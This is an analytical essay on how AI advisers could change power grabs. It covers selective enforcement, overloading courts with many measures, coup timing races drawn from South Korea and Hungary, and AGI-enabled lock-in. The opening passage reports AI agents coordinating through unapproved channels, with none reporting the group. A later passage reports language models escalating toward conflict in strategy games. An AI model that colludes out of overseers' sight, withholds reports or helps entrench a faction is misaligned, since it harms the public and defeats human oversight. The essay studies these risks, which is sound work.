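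AI agents can coordinate through channels that nobody has approved, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the research organisation METR. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group. This gives people less reason to expect AI agents to expose a plot, but it is also a risk for a faction, since its own agents might make arrangements it doesn't know about.

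Using thousands of AI agents could bring back the risk that one of a plot's many participants reports it. If each agent had an independent one in a thousand chance of reporting the plot, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 did so. But copies of one model may behave so alike that 5,000 of them would be little more likely to report the plot than one. A report also has to reach someone outside the faction, and a faction that owns the computers the agents run on can block most channels.

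## Making many institutional moves at once

Leaders who hold office can issue decrees, make appointments and pass laws openly, but they often lack the labour to do many of these things at once. Somebody has to draft each measure, find staff to carry it out, schedule it after any measures it depends on, and track how the courts and the opposition respond. If a ministry can manage only three large reforms a year, most of its legal powers will go unused, even if the minister wants to use them.

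Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to bring such powers into use, and they worry in particular that leaders will enforce the law selectively. Suppose a city has 10,000 restaurants and enough inspectors to visit 1,000 a year. If AI could check the records of all 10,000, it might find small breaches in most of them. The mayor could then prosecute only the owners who support the opposition, and each prosecution would look reasonable by itself.

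Some governments already do this with human staff. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele 2018) describes elected leaders who use their mandate and lawful methods to dismantle the limits on their power, with "a phalanx of lawyers" instead of soldiers. They get opponents evicted over technical violations or denied benefits on technical grounds, which courts seldom treat as a breach of basic rights. They also copy one another. Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, which opened up nearly half of its lower-court presidencies, and Egypt's government later proposed the same thing. A good strategic adviser could help such a leader find methods that work without waiting for somebody else to find them first.

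These changes tend to be gradual for reasons besides a shortage of labour. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, notes that executive aggrandizement weakens checks one by one. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, concluded from 16 cases that small steps divide and disorient the opposition. A leader with unlimited staff might therefore still choose to go slowly. Making 50 changes in a month could overwhelm opponents, but it could also convince them that they face a single threat and should unite.

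### Germany, Hungary and the United States

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. On 28 February, the day after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. On 23 March, parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even unconstitutional ones. On 14 July alone, 165 days after Hitler took office, the cabinet outlawed every party except the Nazis, authorised compulsory sterilisation and made it possible to strip people of their citizenship.

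Violence explains much of the Nazis' speed. The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority, and the Nazis got it after arresting Communist deputies or driving them into hiding, with armed paramilitaries standing in the chamber. The order of the moves also mattered, because once the Act had made parliament's consent unnecessary, the government needed little more than a cabinet meeting to pass each later law.

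Hungary's government changed the constitution quickly without such violence. Kovács and Tóth (2011) report in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* that Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally won 263 of 386 seats in April 2010 with 53% of the vote. This gave them the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, which required no approval from a second chamber or a referendum. Parliament changed it ten times within half a year and replaced it in April 2011. An older rule required four-fifths of deputies to agree on how to prepare a new constitution, but two-thirds could repeal that rule, and they did so in July 2010.

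Fidesz also used its majority to shorten the lawmaking process. In testimony to a US government commission, Scheppele (2013), a former researcher at Hungary's Constitutional Court, explained that individual deputies introduced many of the bills because bills introduced that way skip public consultation. A new rule let two-thirds of parliament end debate on any subject. She described thousands of pages of new law and said even Hungarian lawyers could not keep up.

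*The Quality of Hungarian Legislation 1998-2012* (Czibik and Tóth, 2014) found that Hungary published about 19 new laws a month after the 2010 election, compared with at most 15 under any earlier government since 1990. It also found that the average time from bill to published law fell to 41 days, about half the average under the previous government.

These changes happened without AI, and a two-thirds majority made them feasible. A government with 55% of the seats could not have amended the constitution even once, however good its advice. Better planning matters more for leaders who have to work with the powers they already hold, because they may have many powers and use only a few of them.

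People disagree about whether Fidesz was dismantling a democracy or completing one. Hungary had never adopted an entirely new constitution after communism, since the 1989 text was formally a revision of the 1949 one. Hungarian Review's *May There Be Peace, Freedom and Accord* argues that neither the last Communist-controlled parliament nor the talks that shaped the 1989 changes had a democratic mandate. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012), in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, object that the new order left few checks on the government and put its loyalists in long-term posts where they could veto what later governments did.

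Fidesz lost power in April 2026. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 138 of 199 seats, also with 53% of the vote, according to *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) from PISM, a Polish research institute. The result counts against Scheppele's 2018 warning that voters would find such leaders impossible to remove. It also lets Tisza do what Fidesz did. Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) calls a two-thirds majority "domestically unlimited power", whoever has it. But the old government's appointees could still slow the new one down. The Centre for European Reform pointed out that to remove the president, an Orbán ally, Tisza would need either a constitutional amendment or the consent of a Constitutional Court friendly to Fidesz.

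In the United States, Donald Trump relied more on orders than on new laws. He signed more than 200 executive orders in 2025, compared with 220 in the four years of his first term. His opponents sped up too. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took more than 230 legal actions against him in the first year of his second term, compared with 434 in his entire first term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The yearly rate of executive orders roughly quadrupled, while the ACLU's rate of legal actions roughly doubled, though many other groups were also suing.

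Counts of the lawsuits vary because trackers differ in what they include and how they count it. Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2026) gives The New York Times's figure of more than 600 in the first year, while Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Faces Court Battles on Troops, Immigration in 2026* (2025) counts at least 211 major challenges in 2025. Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker* focuses on national security and counts a suit and its appeals as one case. Just Security had the longest list, which passed 1,000 cases on 19 November 2026 (Goodman, 2026, *Milestone Crossed*).

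EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026) reports Just Security's finding that the challengers won some relief in 66% of the cases with a ruling. Opponents choose what to challenge, and many of the orders were temporary, so this doesn't mean that 66% of the administration's actions were unlawful.

Each side sees the litigation as evidence of the other's abuses. A lawyer at the Article III Foundation, which supports the administration, told The Washington Times (2025) that the suits amounted to "judicial lawfare". Democracy Forward (2026), which litigates against the administration, counts more than 20 cases in which courts noted that the administration had not complied with their orders.

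### An AI tool for repealing regulations

The Trump administration also tried to use AI to make many changes at once. In July 2025, reporters learned that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led, had built a tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that the plan was to eliminate half of them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

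According to The National CIO Review's *Federal Deregulation Accelerates with DOGE's New AI-Powered System*, agencies were to finish their AI-assisted reviews by 1 September 2025 and submit formal proposals for repeal by 20 January 2026. To propose 100,000 repeals between those dates, they would have had to cover about 700 regulations a day. One proposal can cover many regulations, but the agencies also had to invite public comments and respond to them.

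During its trial at the housing department, the tool wrongly judged in a couple of places that a rule went beyond the law, according to an employee quoted in Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. Someone who knew the subject had to catch such errors, so the tool's speed was of limited use without enough people to check its work.

DOGE did not last until the deadline (The Regulatory Review, *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started*, December 2025). There seems to be no public tally of how many repeals the tool produced. The administration kept trying to repeal rules in other ways. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, the president argued in a memorandum that recent Supreme Court decisions let agencies repeal some rules immediately, without public comment.

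Americans for Prosperity Foundation expected resistance in the courts, although it favours deregulation. Its *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* predicted swift legal challenges and noted that courts often examine whether an agency gave good reasons for a repeal. AI could greatly reduce the work of listing 100,000 rules for repeal, but defending the repeals would still take lawyers' and judges' time.

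### A backlog in the courts

If a government adopts 20 contested measures a month, its opponents challenge all of them, and the courts can decide 25 cases a month, no backlog forms. Twenty is realistic, since Hungary passed about 19 laws a month and Turkey passed more than 500 in Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's first two years in office, or about 21 a month, though many of those laws were probably uncontested.

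Now suppose that both sides get equally good AI advisers. The government triples its output to 60 measures a month, and its opponents triple theirs to 60 challenges, so they still challenge every measure. But judges have to read the arguments, hear the parties and agree on a decision, and better tools let them decide only 30 cases a month. After t months, the number of undecided cases is

B(t) = (60 − 30) × t,

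or 360 after a year. If the courts take cases in order, a challenge filed at the end of the year will wait 12 months for a ruling. Unless a judge suspends the measure, it stays in force all that time.

The government's lawyers are no better than their opponents, and it may lose as large a share of its cases as before, but it gains because it loses them later. A year's delay may be long enough to hold an election under rules that a court will eventually strike down, or to dismiss officials who will have found other jobs by the time they win. The courts' capacity is therefore an absolute threshold, because once the government can produce more than 30 contested measures a month, arguing the challenges better does not stop the backlog from growing.

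The model fits some court systems better than others. US federal trial courts have more than 600 judges and receive several hundred thousand civil cases a year, so 1,000 challenges in 22 months were far too few to overload them. Capacity is more limited at the Supreme Court, which hears arguments in only about 60 cases a year, and in countries such as Hungary, where a single court decides whether laws are constitutional.

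### What could stop the backlog from growing

One ruling can settle many cases. If each ruling settled two challenges on average, 30 rulings a month would be enough to keep up with 60 measures. A ruling is likely to settle several challenges when the measures rest on the same legal claim, such as that an emergency gives the president certain powers, and less likely to do so when they rest on 60 different laws.

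In the United States, opponents may also need many rulings to stop one measure unless they sue as a class. According to *Legal affairs of the second Trump presidency*, the US Supreme Court decided in June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, that a preliminary injunction can protect only the plaintiffs and cannot block an order nationwide. In Hungary, parliament could undo rulings by amending the constitution. Scheppele told the US commission that an amendment in March 2013 put laws the Constitutional Court had struck down into the constitution and barred the court from reviewing the substance of amendments.

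Courts can also suspend measures while they consider them. If a hearing on suspension takes a tenth as long as a full one, sixty such hearings a month take as much time as six full cases. Judges can then finish only 24 full cases a month instead of 30, and the backlog reaches 432 after a year. But if they suspend two-thirds of the measures, only 144 are in force, compared with 360 without suspensions. This is probably the courts' best defence against many measures at once. It works less well if a higher court lifts the suspensions, as the US Supreme Court did in several cases in 2025.

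If every challenge automatically suspended a measure, the opposition would gain the advantage. Its advisers could challenge everything the government did, and the backlog would keep lawful measures out of force as well as unlawful ones. This is a good reason to require a judge to approve each suspension, even though the courts may not have time to review each one.

AI might also help judges more than the model assumes. If AI can do a share f of the work on each case in almost no time, a court that used to decide 25 cases a month can decide

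25 / (1 − f).

The increase to 30 assumes that f is one-sixth. Reaching 60 would require f to be about 58%. AI could plausibly do that much of the work if judges spend most of their time on research and drafting, but not if they spend most of it on hearings and discussions with colleagues. People may also object to a court in which AI writes most of the judgments, particularly if the government chose the system.

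Appointing more judges would work too, but the government often has a say in choosing them. Hungary expanded its Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and within three years Fidesz had chosen nine of the 15. *Autocratic Legalism* notes that critics of such expansions in Hungary and Turkey could not tell whether the government was packing the courts or giving them the help they needed, because the courts were also getting more kinds of cases. A growing backlog would make court packing easier to justify.

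The officials who carry out the government's measures may also be a bottleneck. If ministries can put only 25 of the 60 measures into effect each month, courts that can decide 30 could rule on each one before it takes effect, provided they hear the most urgent cases first. The other 35 measures would pile up in the ministries, where they would do less harm. But some measures need hardly any work to carry out. Bermeo reports that after a 2014 law gave Turkey's justice minister more power over the judiciary, more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months. A government could also remove this bottleneck by replacing officials with AI.

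Working quickly also leads to mistakes. Czibik and Tóth found that Hungary's parliament amended 26% of the laws published in 2011 and 22% of those from 2012 within a year, compared with 4% to 17% in the preceding years. They suspect the laws were poorly prepared, though economic turbulence can also make quick amendments necessary. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, calls the worst of the laws produced since 2010 "legislative basket cases". But a government with a safe majority can correct its mistakes with another vote, so they may do it little harm.

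A flawed measure still has an effect until a court rules on it. Suppose haste makes 60% of the measures unlawful, or 36 a month. If the courts choose cases at random, they strike down 18 of these each month and leave 18 in force, so 216 unlawful measures are in force after a year. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because courts can rule on an obvious mistake faster than on a subtle one.

Opponents could also ask the courts to hear the most important cases first. A good adviser might tell them that only ten of this month's 60 measures threaten the constitution, and the courts have time to hear ten. The backlog would then consist mostly of minor disputes. This works only if judges agree to reorder their cases and the danger comes from individual measures that someone can identify.

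Scheppele argues that the danger often lies in how rules combine, so a rule that is harmless in one democracy may be harmful in another. For example, Hungary let a quarter of the deputies refer a law to the Constitutional Court. The opposition held a third of the seats, but it was split between the centre-left and the far right, who would have had to act together. Ending every citizen's right to bring a challenge therefore did more damage than it would have done with a united opposition. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of measures, from 190 pairs among 20 measures to 1,770 among 60. AI could help opponents search those pairs, but they would still have to persuade a court to consider two lawful-looking measures together.

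The result depends above all on the assumption that human limits slow the courts more than they slow the government. If the government's output grows by a factor of a and the courts' capacity by a factor of c, a backlog forms when 20a is greater than 25c, or

a > 1.25c.

In the example, a is 3 and c is 1.2. If the courts' capacity had also tripled, they could decide 75 cases a month and would keep up. They would also keep up if the government were as constrained as they are. A prime minister who has to win over a coalition partner and a second chamber for every measure might pass only a fifth more, or 24 a month, even with an excellent adviser. Governments with secure majorities can often remove such constraints, as Fidesz did when it cut short consultation and debate. Courts have much less freedom to save time this way, because a fair trial requires hearing both sides.

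## Securing control before opposition can form

A court that needs months to decide a case cannot stop a coup that will be over by morning. On the first night, the outcome depends on whether soldiers, police officers and politicians go along, and each has a few hours to decide. If the plotters seem to control the capital before enough of these people have agreed to resist, most of them may never try.

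### Why officers back the side they expect to win

Davidson explained how ten soldiers could carry out a coup by arguing that soldiers try to end up on the winning side. That argument comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which used data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviews with officers in Ghana. Earlier writers had described a coup as a battle, which the more capable side wins, or as an election, in which officers choose the side they agree with. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers told Singh that their political views had little to do with their choice, and that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers mattered more.

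Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose an army has ten commanders, and each will join a coup only if he expects at least five of the other nine to join. If they all expect this, all ten join and the coup succeeds, but if none of them expects it, nobody joins and the coup fails. Either outcome is possible whether or not the commanders like the government.

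Coup plotters try to make their success look settled, often by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won. The announcement can come true because officers believe it. A broadcast works better than private phone calls because each officer knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that others know.

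Defenders can use the same method. During the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament building.

In Singh's data, about two-thirds of coup attempts led by generals succeeded, compared with about two-fifths of those led by middle-ranking officers and just over a quarter of those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Singh argues that generals succeed more often because they can use their connections and control over information to convince others that the outcome is already decided.

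Success rates also depend on when plotters choose to act, as Capozza argues in *When Coups Win*. If plotters always wait until they have an even chance, half of all coups will succeed, however strong or weak the governments are. Better planning might then lead to more attempts without changing the share that succeed, so a steady success rate would be poor evidence that AI advice had made no difference.

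Giving every commander an equally good adviser would not remove the coordination problem. One commander's adviser might predict that the others will join whoever seems to be winning, but their advisers would be predicting the same about him. It would still be possible for everyone to join or for nobody to. Good advisers might be harder to fool with a false broadcast, which would help a government that still had most of the army behind it.

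Orbach thinks Singh underestimates the role of beliefs and civilians, partly because seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely took place in Ghana. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers considered joining them. Then the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put down the revolt, and nobody important could keep supporting it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station and declared victory on air, much as Singh's theory would recommend. President Erdoğan responded through an iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases fit the idea that officers back the side they expect to win, but they suggest that officers look beyond the army when judging which side that is.

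### How resistance gathers

Citizens who might resist a coup also watch one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by supposing that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest before that person will.

Suppose 100 people are near a parliament building. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, a third needs two, and so on up to someone who needs 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the first person protests alone and nobody joins, although 99 of the 100 are as willing as before.

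The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People under a dictatorship hide their opposition, so the government and its opponents don't know how many would join a protest that had already started. An AI adviser would also have trouble finding out, since many people have never told anyone whether they would join, and some do not know themselves.

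Such a chain also takes time. If each person needs a minute to notice that the crowd has grown, 100 people need more than an hour and a half to gather. Soldiers who arrive after 30 minutes will meet only about 30 of them, and the other 70 may then stay home.

### South Korea, 3 and 4 December 2024

South Korea's parliament defeated an attempted takeover in a single night. President Yoon Suk Yeol had been discussing martial law with senior military figures since at least March 2024, and by September a close ally was defence minister. Yoon went on television at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December and declared martial law a few minutes later, accusing the opposition, which controlled parliament, of plotting against the state.

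The opposition called an emergency session of the National Assembly at 10:40, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung broadcast live from his car and asked people to come and help lawmakers get in. The leader of Yoon's party also called for parliament to cancel the declaration.

A military decree banning all political activity took effect at 11 p.m., and within minutes police were blocking the Assembly's gates. Lee and the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over a fence. Meanwhile, special forces were waiting in helicopters outside Seoul's restricted airspace because the officers who controlled it did not know what the flights were for. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the wait lasted 12 minutes, until 11:11, but according to other accounts the helicopters were not cleared until 11:31. They reached the Assembly shortly before midnight.

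Woo got to the main chamber at about 12:35 a.m., around when soldiers broke windows to enter the building. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. According to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*, Woo opened the session at 12:47. Yoon phoned the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, and told him to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, but Kwak did not do it.

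Just after 1 a.m., all 190 lawmakers present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024) reports that the vote came 157 minutes after the declaration. Soldiers began to withdraw within minutes of the vote, but Yoon took more than three hours to accept the result. His cabinet lifted martial law at 4:30.

Reluctance slowed the soldiers at least as much as bad planning did. The Korea Times (2024) reports that troops sent to seize the election commission's servers thought the order was illegal and went to eat instant noodles at a convenience store. The Constitutional Court, as quoted by The Asia Business Daily, later attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police doing their jobs half-heartedly. Many officers doubted that the president would win, or did not want him to, even though in Singh's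 terms having the defence minister on his side should have left him unusually well placed to convince them that he would.

The law gave the resistance a clear goal. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so the lawmakers did not have to spend the night debating what to do. But this rule was not enough by itself. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that a president ignored such a vote in 1952.

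Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Yoon said he had meant martial law only as a warning about the opposition's obstruction. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court rejected this defence because martial law requires an actual crisis that the police cannot handle alone.

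In February 2026, a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges considered sending the army to obstruct the Assembly the decisive act, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty on appeal, and the ruling is scheduled for January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). In a separate case, an appeal ruling cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 for approving drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). These judgments came too late to affect the night itself, but officers who receive similar orders in future will know that Yoon was punished.

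In 1980, soldiers closed the same parliament before anyone could meet there. General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law to the whole country on the night of 17 May, and 98 troops occupied the Assembly building at about 1:45 the next morning. Parliament could no longer function, according to a court ruling cited by The Asia Business Daily. People in the city of Gwangju rose up that day, but the rest of the country did not follow, and the army crushed the uprising by 27 May. Speed was only part of the reason the takeover succeeded. Chun had seized control of the army five months earlier, and most of the country was already under martial law, so officers had little doubt about who would win.

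### A model of the race

Lawmakers in Seoul needed about two and a half hours to respond, and they spent much of that time getting to the building and past the police. An AI adviser could have helped them find an open route, but they would still have needed time to cross the city. A side's response floor is the shortest time in which it can react, however good its advice.

Suppose a plot takes 12 hours to secure control, and its opponents start responding at the same moment and need 6 hours to stop it. If AI advice makes everything on both sides k times faster, the plot takes 12/k hours and the response takes 6/k. The response still takes half as long as the plot, so the opponents win whatever the value of k.

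Now suppose that 3 of the defenders' 6 hours are a fixed floor, because people have to travel, meet and vote. The response then takes 3 + 3/k hours. The plot finishes first if

12/k < 3 + 3/k, which means k > 3.

The defenders' advisers are always as good as the plotters'. Better advice still makes the plot feasible, because it shortens every step of the plot but only half of the defenders' steps.

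If the plot has the same 3-hour floor, it takes 3 + 9/k hours. This is always longer than 3 + 3/k, so the two times no longer cross.

| How many times faster (k) | Plot with no floor | Response with a 3-hour floor | Plot with a 3-hour floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Defenders can still lose when both sides have the same floor, because their lead shrinks from 6 hours to 36 minutes if both sides become ten times faster. With a lead that small, a delay from a traffic jam could change who wins.

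The plot's floor may also be above zero but still lower than the defenders'. With a floor of one hour, the plot becomes faster than the response at k = 4, and with a floor of two hours, at k = 7. If advice keeps improving, the side with the lower floor eventually finishes first, even if it was far slower at the start.

Assuming that both sides start together favors the defenders. If they notice the plot only a third of the way through, after 4/k hours, they complete their response 3 + 7/k hours after the plot begins, and the plot wins once k exceeds 5/3. Secrecy in the early steps is therefore very valuable to the plotters.

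According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, if technology changes ten times faster and people do not, it is as though people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Rules also put a floor under how long some decisions take. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which the paper suggests as a possible reason why a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

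There is also a limit to how much planning can speed up plotters who depend on people. Yoon's helicopters had to fly to Seoul, and then the soldiers had to be willing to use force. Good advice might have settled the flight clearance in advance, but it is much less clear that it could have changed Kwak's mind. A leader with an automated army would not need to change anyone's mind, but that would be an advantage in force, not in planning.

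### Lowering the defenders' floor

Defenders can do some of the slow work in advance. Standing orders might specify where lawmakers will meet if soldiers close parliament, and who takes command if the army chief joins a coup. If this cuts the response floor from three hours to one, both sides have to become nine times faster, rather than three, before a plot with no floor overtakes the response.

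Prior commitments make people more willing to act. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called for a general strike on the night of Yoon's declaration. If all the large unions had publicly promised beforehand to strike against any attempt to close parliament, each member would have had more reason to expect others to join. In Granovetter's model, a person who means to keep such a promise no longer waits for others to act. Commitments from army officers might matter even more, because each officer would know that others had promised not to take part.

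Automatic safeguards take effect without a decision. For example, a law could end martial law after six hours unless parliament votes to continue it. With such a law, lawmakers would not have had to climb fences, but it would be dangerous if a real invasion prevented parliament from meeting. Like the vote of 1952, the expiry would also have little effect if the army ignored it.

False alarms are the main difficulty with safeguards that detect coups automatically. Suppose a system monitors the army and wrongly reports a coup on one day in 1,000. If a real attempt happens once in 50 years, the system will raise about 18 false alarms for each one. If every alarm suspends the president's command of the army, the safeguard will cause far more crises than it prevents, and a faction could set it off on purpose.

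In September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed American missiles approaching, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Waiting for a person to assess an alarm increases the minimum response time, but may also prevent a disaster. A false alarm does much less harm if the automatic steps are small and easy to undo, such as calling lawmakers to parliament and warning regional commanders, while people decide about anything drastic.

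### Strategy at machine speed

Each side can also shorten the time it needs to act by letting AI systems make decisions without waiting for people. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines national governments doing this and expects them to exchange dozens of moves a day as their AI systems look for an advantage. Leaders might fear that taking back control would make them too slow to respond, and so end up unable to direct the contest.

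Mazarr gave strategic scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them react to one another's moves. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could get drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he used only a few models and scenarios, so it is too limited to show how often such spirals would happen.

He writes about rivalry between countries, but factions would have a similar incentive. A government and its army might each fear that the other is about to move against it. If both hand their decisions to AI systems, the government's system might react to an unusual troop movement by dismissing a general, and the army's might react by occupying the ministry. This could happen even if neither side had planned a coup. Both would have done better if a person had phoned to ask what the troops were doing, but waiting would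 have been risky for either side if the other did not wait too.

### From the first day to lock-in

Seizing power is much easier than keeping it permanently. Park Chung-hee led several thousand troops into Seoul early on 16 May 1961, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), and ruled South Korea for nearly 20 years until his spy chief assassinated him. Chun Doo-hwan ruled for less than a decade, and mass protests forced his government to accept democratic elections in 1987. Neither man achieved lock-in, a state of control that later opposition cannot reverse.

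Advanced AI might make lock-in possible. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. The institution would have to preserve a record of those goals, act on them faithfully and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

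Preserving the record is the easiest part, because computers can compare copies and repair damaged ones. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies of its founding goals, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, and restores them all every year to the version most copies share. The chance that five or more are corrupted in the same year is about one in 80 million.

Acting on the goals is harder, because rulers age and die and their successors want different things. Finnveden and colleagues propose that AI systems that understand the founders' goals could carry them out instead. A regime could store unchanged versions of these systems and consult them whenever it was unclear how to apply an old goal to a new situation. It could also replace any system whose goals seemed to have drifted. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials too, the regime would no longer depend on people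 who might refuse orders or assassinate the ruler.

All of this assumes that the AI has the goals its founders intended. If it has misunderstood them, its copies will preserve the misunderstanding. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later made a much more thorough argument.

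The main objection is that rivals in other countries may still be able to disrupt the regime, and their AI may be just as good. Finnveden and colleagues partly accept this, because their argument for extreme stability assumes an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power. Few factions that seize a capital have anything close to that backing. A regime with nuclear weapons might still deter invasion for a long time, but it would have to keep up with decades of new technology in other countries.

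Opponents at home may be in a worse position than foreign rivals, because they can lose access to strategic advice after the first day. On the night of 3 December, according to prosecutors, Yoon ordered his interior minister to cut off power and water to news organisations that had criticised him. Nobody carried out the order, but a government that had won could do the same to the computers its opponents relied on for advice, and then only the government would be getting better advice.

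## Shared access, new agreements and common limits

Better planning could also let factions make agreements that nobody can manage today, and some of these would give them less reason to fight. Suppose seven parties are negotiating a power-sharing deal after a civil war. They have to settle 12 issues, such as who runs the police, and each issue has three options, which makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible packages. If each party would accept a fifth of the packages, and one party's preferences have no bearing on another's, then all seven would accept about

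531,441 × 0.2^7 ≈ 7

of them. Negotiators who discussed 100 packages would have roughly a 0.1% chance of coming across one of the seven. Advisers that could predict each party's reaction could go through the whole list. This is an absolute threshold, because finding the deal depends on how many packages the parties can examine.

If any four of the seven parties can impose a deal, the same search can also find worse bargains that leave out the other three. About 850 packages would satisfy a given group of four, and there are 35 such groups, so these deals are much easier to find than deals that satisfy everyone. The excluded parties may still have armies, which they could use to resist.

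### Why factions fight when a deal would cost less

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because fighting destroys things both sides want, some division of the prize should suit both better than a fight. Suppose a president would beat a rebellious general with probability p, and fighting would lose the president c_P and the general c_G, measured as shares of the prize. The president prefers a deal to fighting if it gives him at least p − c_P, and the general prefers it if it leaves the president no more than p + c_G. With p = 0.6 and losses of 0.1 each, both prefer any deal that gives the president between 50% and 70% of the prize. Fearon identified three reasons why rational leaders may fight anyway: they have private information, they cannot commit to keeping a deal, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

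Better forecasting helps most with private information. Suppose the president puts his chance of winning at 80%, but the general puts the president's chance at 40%. The president then wants at least 70% of the prize, and the general will leave him at most 50%. If p_P and p_G are the two estimates of the president's chance, a deal that suits both exists only when

p_P − p_G ≤ c_P + c_G.

If the true chance is 60% and equally good advisers halve both errors, the estimates become 70% and 50%. Both sides would now accept one division, which gives the president 60%.

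However, leaders often have reason to hide what they know. The general cannot prove that 12 battalions will follow him without naming them, and the president would then replace their commanders. Advisers can narrow the disagreement by studying public evidence, but they can also help their own side bluff. They might also reduce the losses from fighting. If each side would lose only 0.01 in a quick coup, their two estimates would have to agree to within two percentage points for a deal to be possible.

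Better advice helps much less when one side can't guarantee that it will keep a promise. Suppose a general has a 50% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance in a year, when the president has automated part of the army. If the losses from fighting equal 10% of the prize for the general, fighting now is worth 40% of the prize to him. The president may promise him 45% permanently, but in a year the general would accept as little as 10% to avoid a fight. A good adviser would only make the general more certain that the president will break the promise.

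Commitment problems seem especially serious within countries. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), found that negotiations ended 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20% of civil wars. She argued that the two sides in a civil war have to give up their separate armies, after which neither can punish the other for breaking the deal. Guarantees from outside powers made settlements much more likely to succeed.

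Fearon doubted that many wars are caused by stakes that can't be divided, because leaders can usually offer something else in return or take turns. Better planning should help them find such offers, but taking turns also depends on a promise to give the other side its turn. In April 2020, Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz agreed to share the post of Israeli prime minister, with Netanyahu going first. Their government collapsed that December, before Gantz's turn, after parliament missed a budget deadline.

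### Verification and defence

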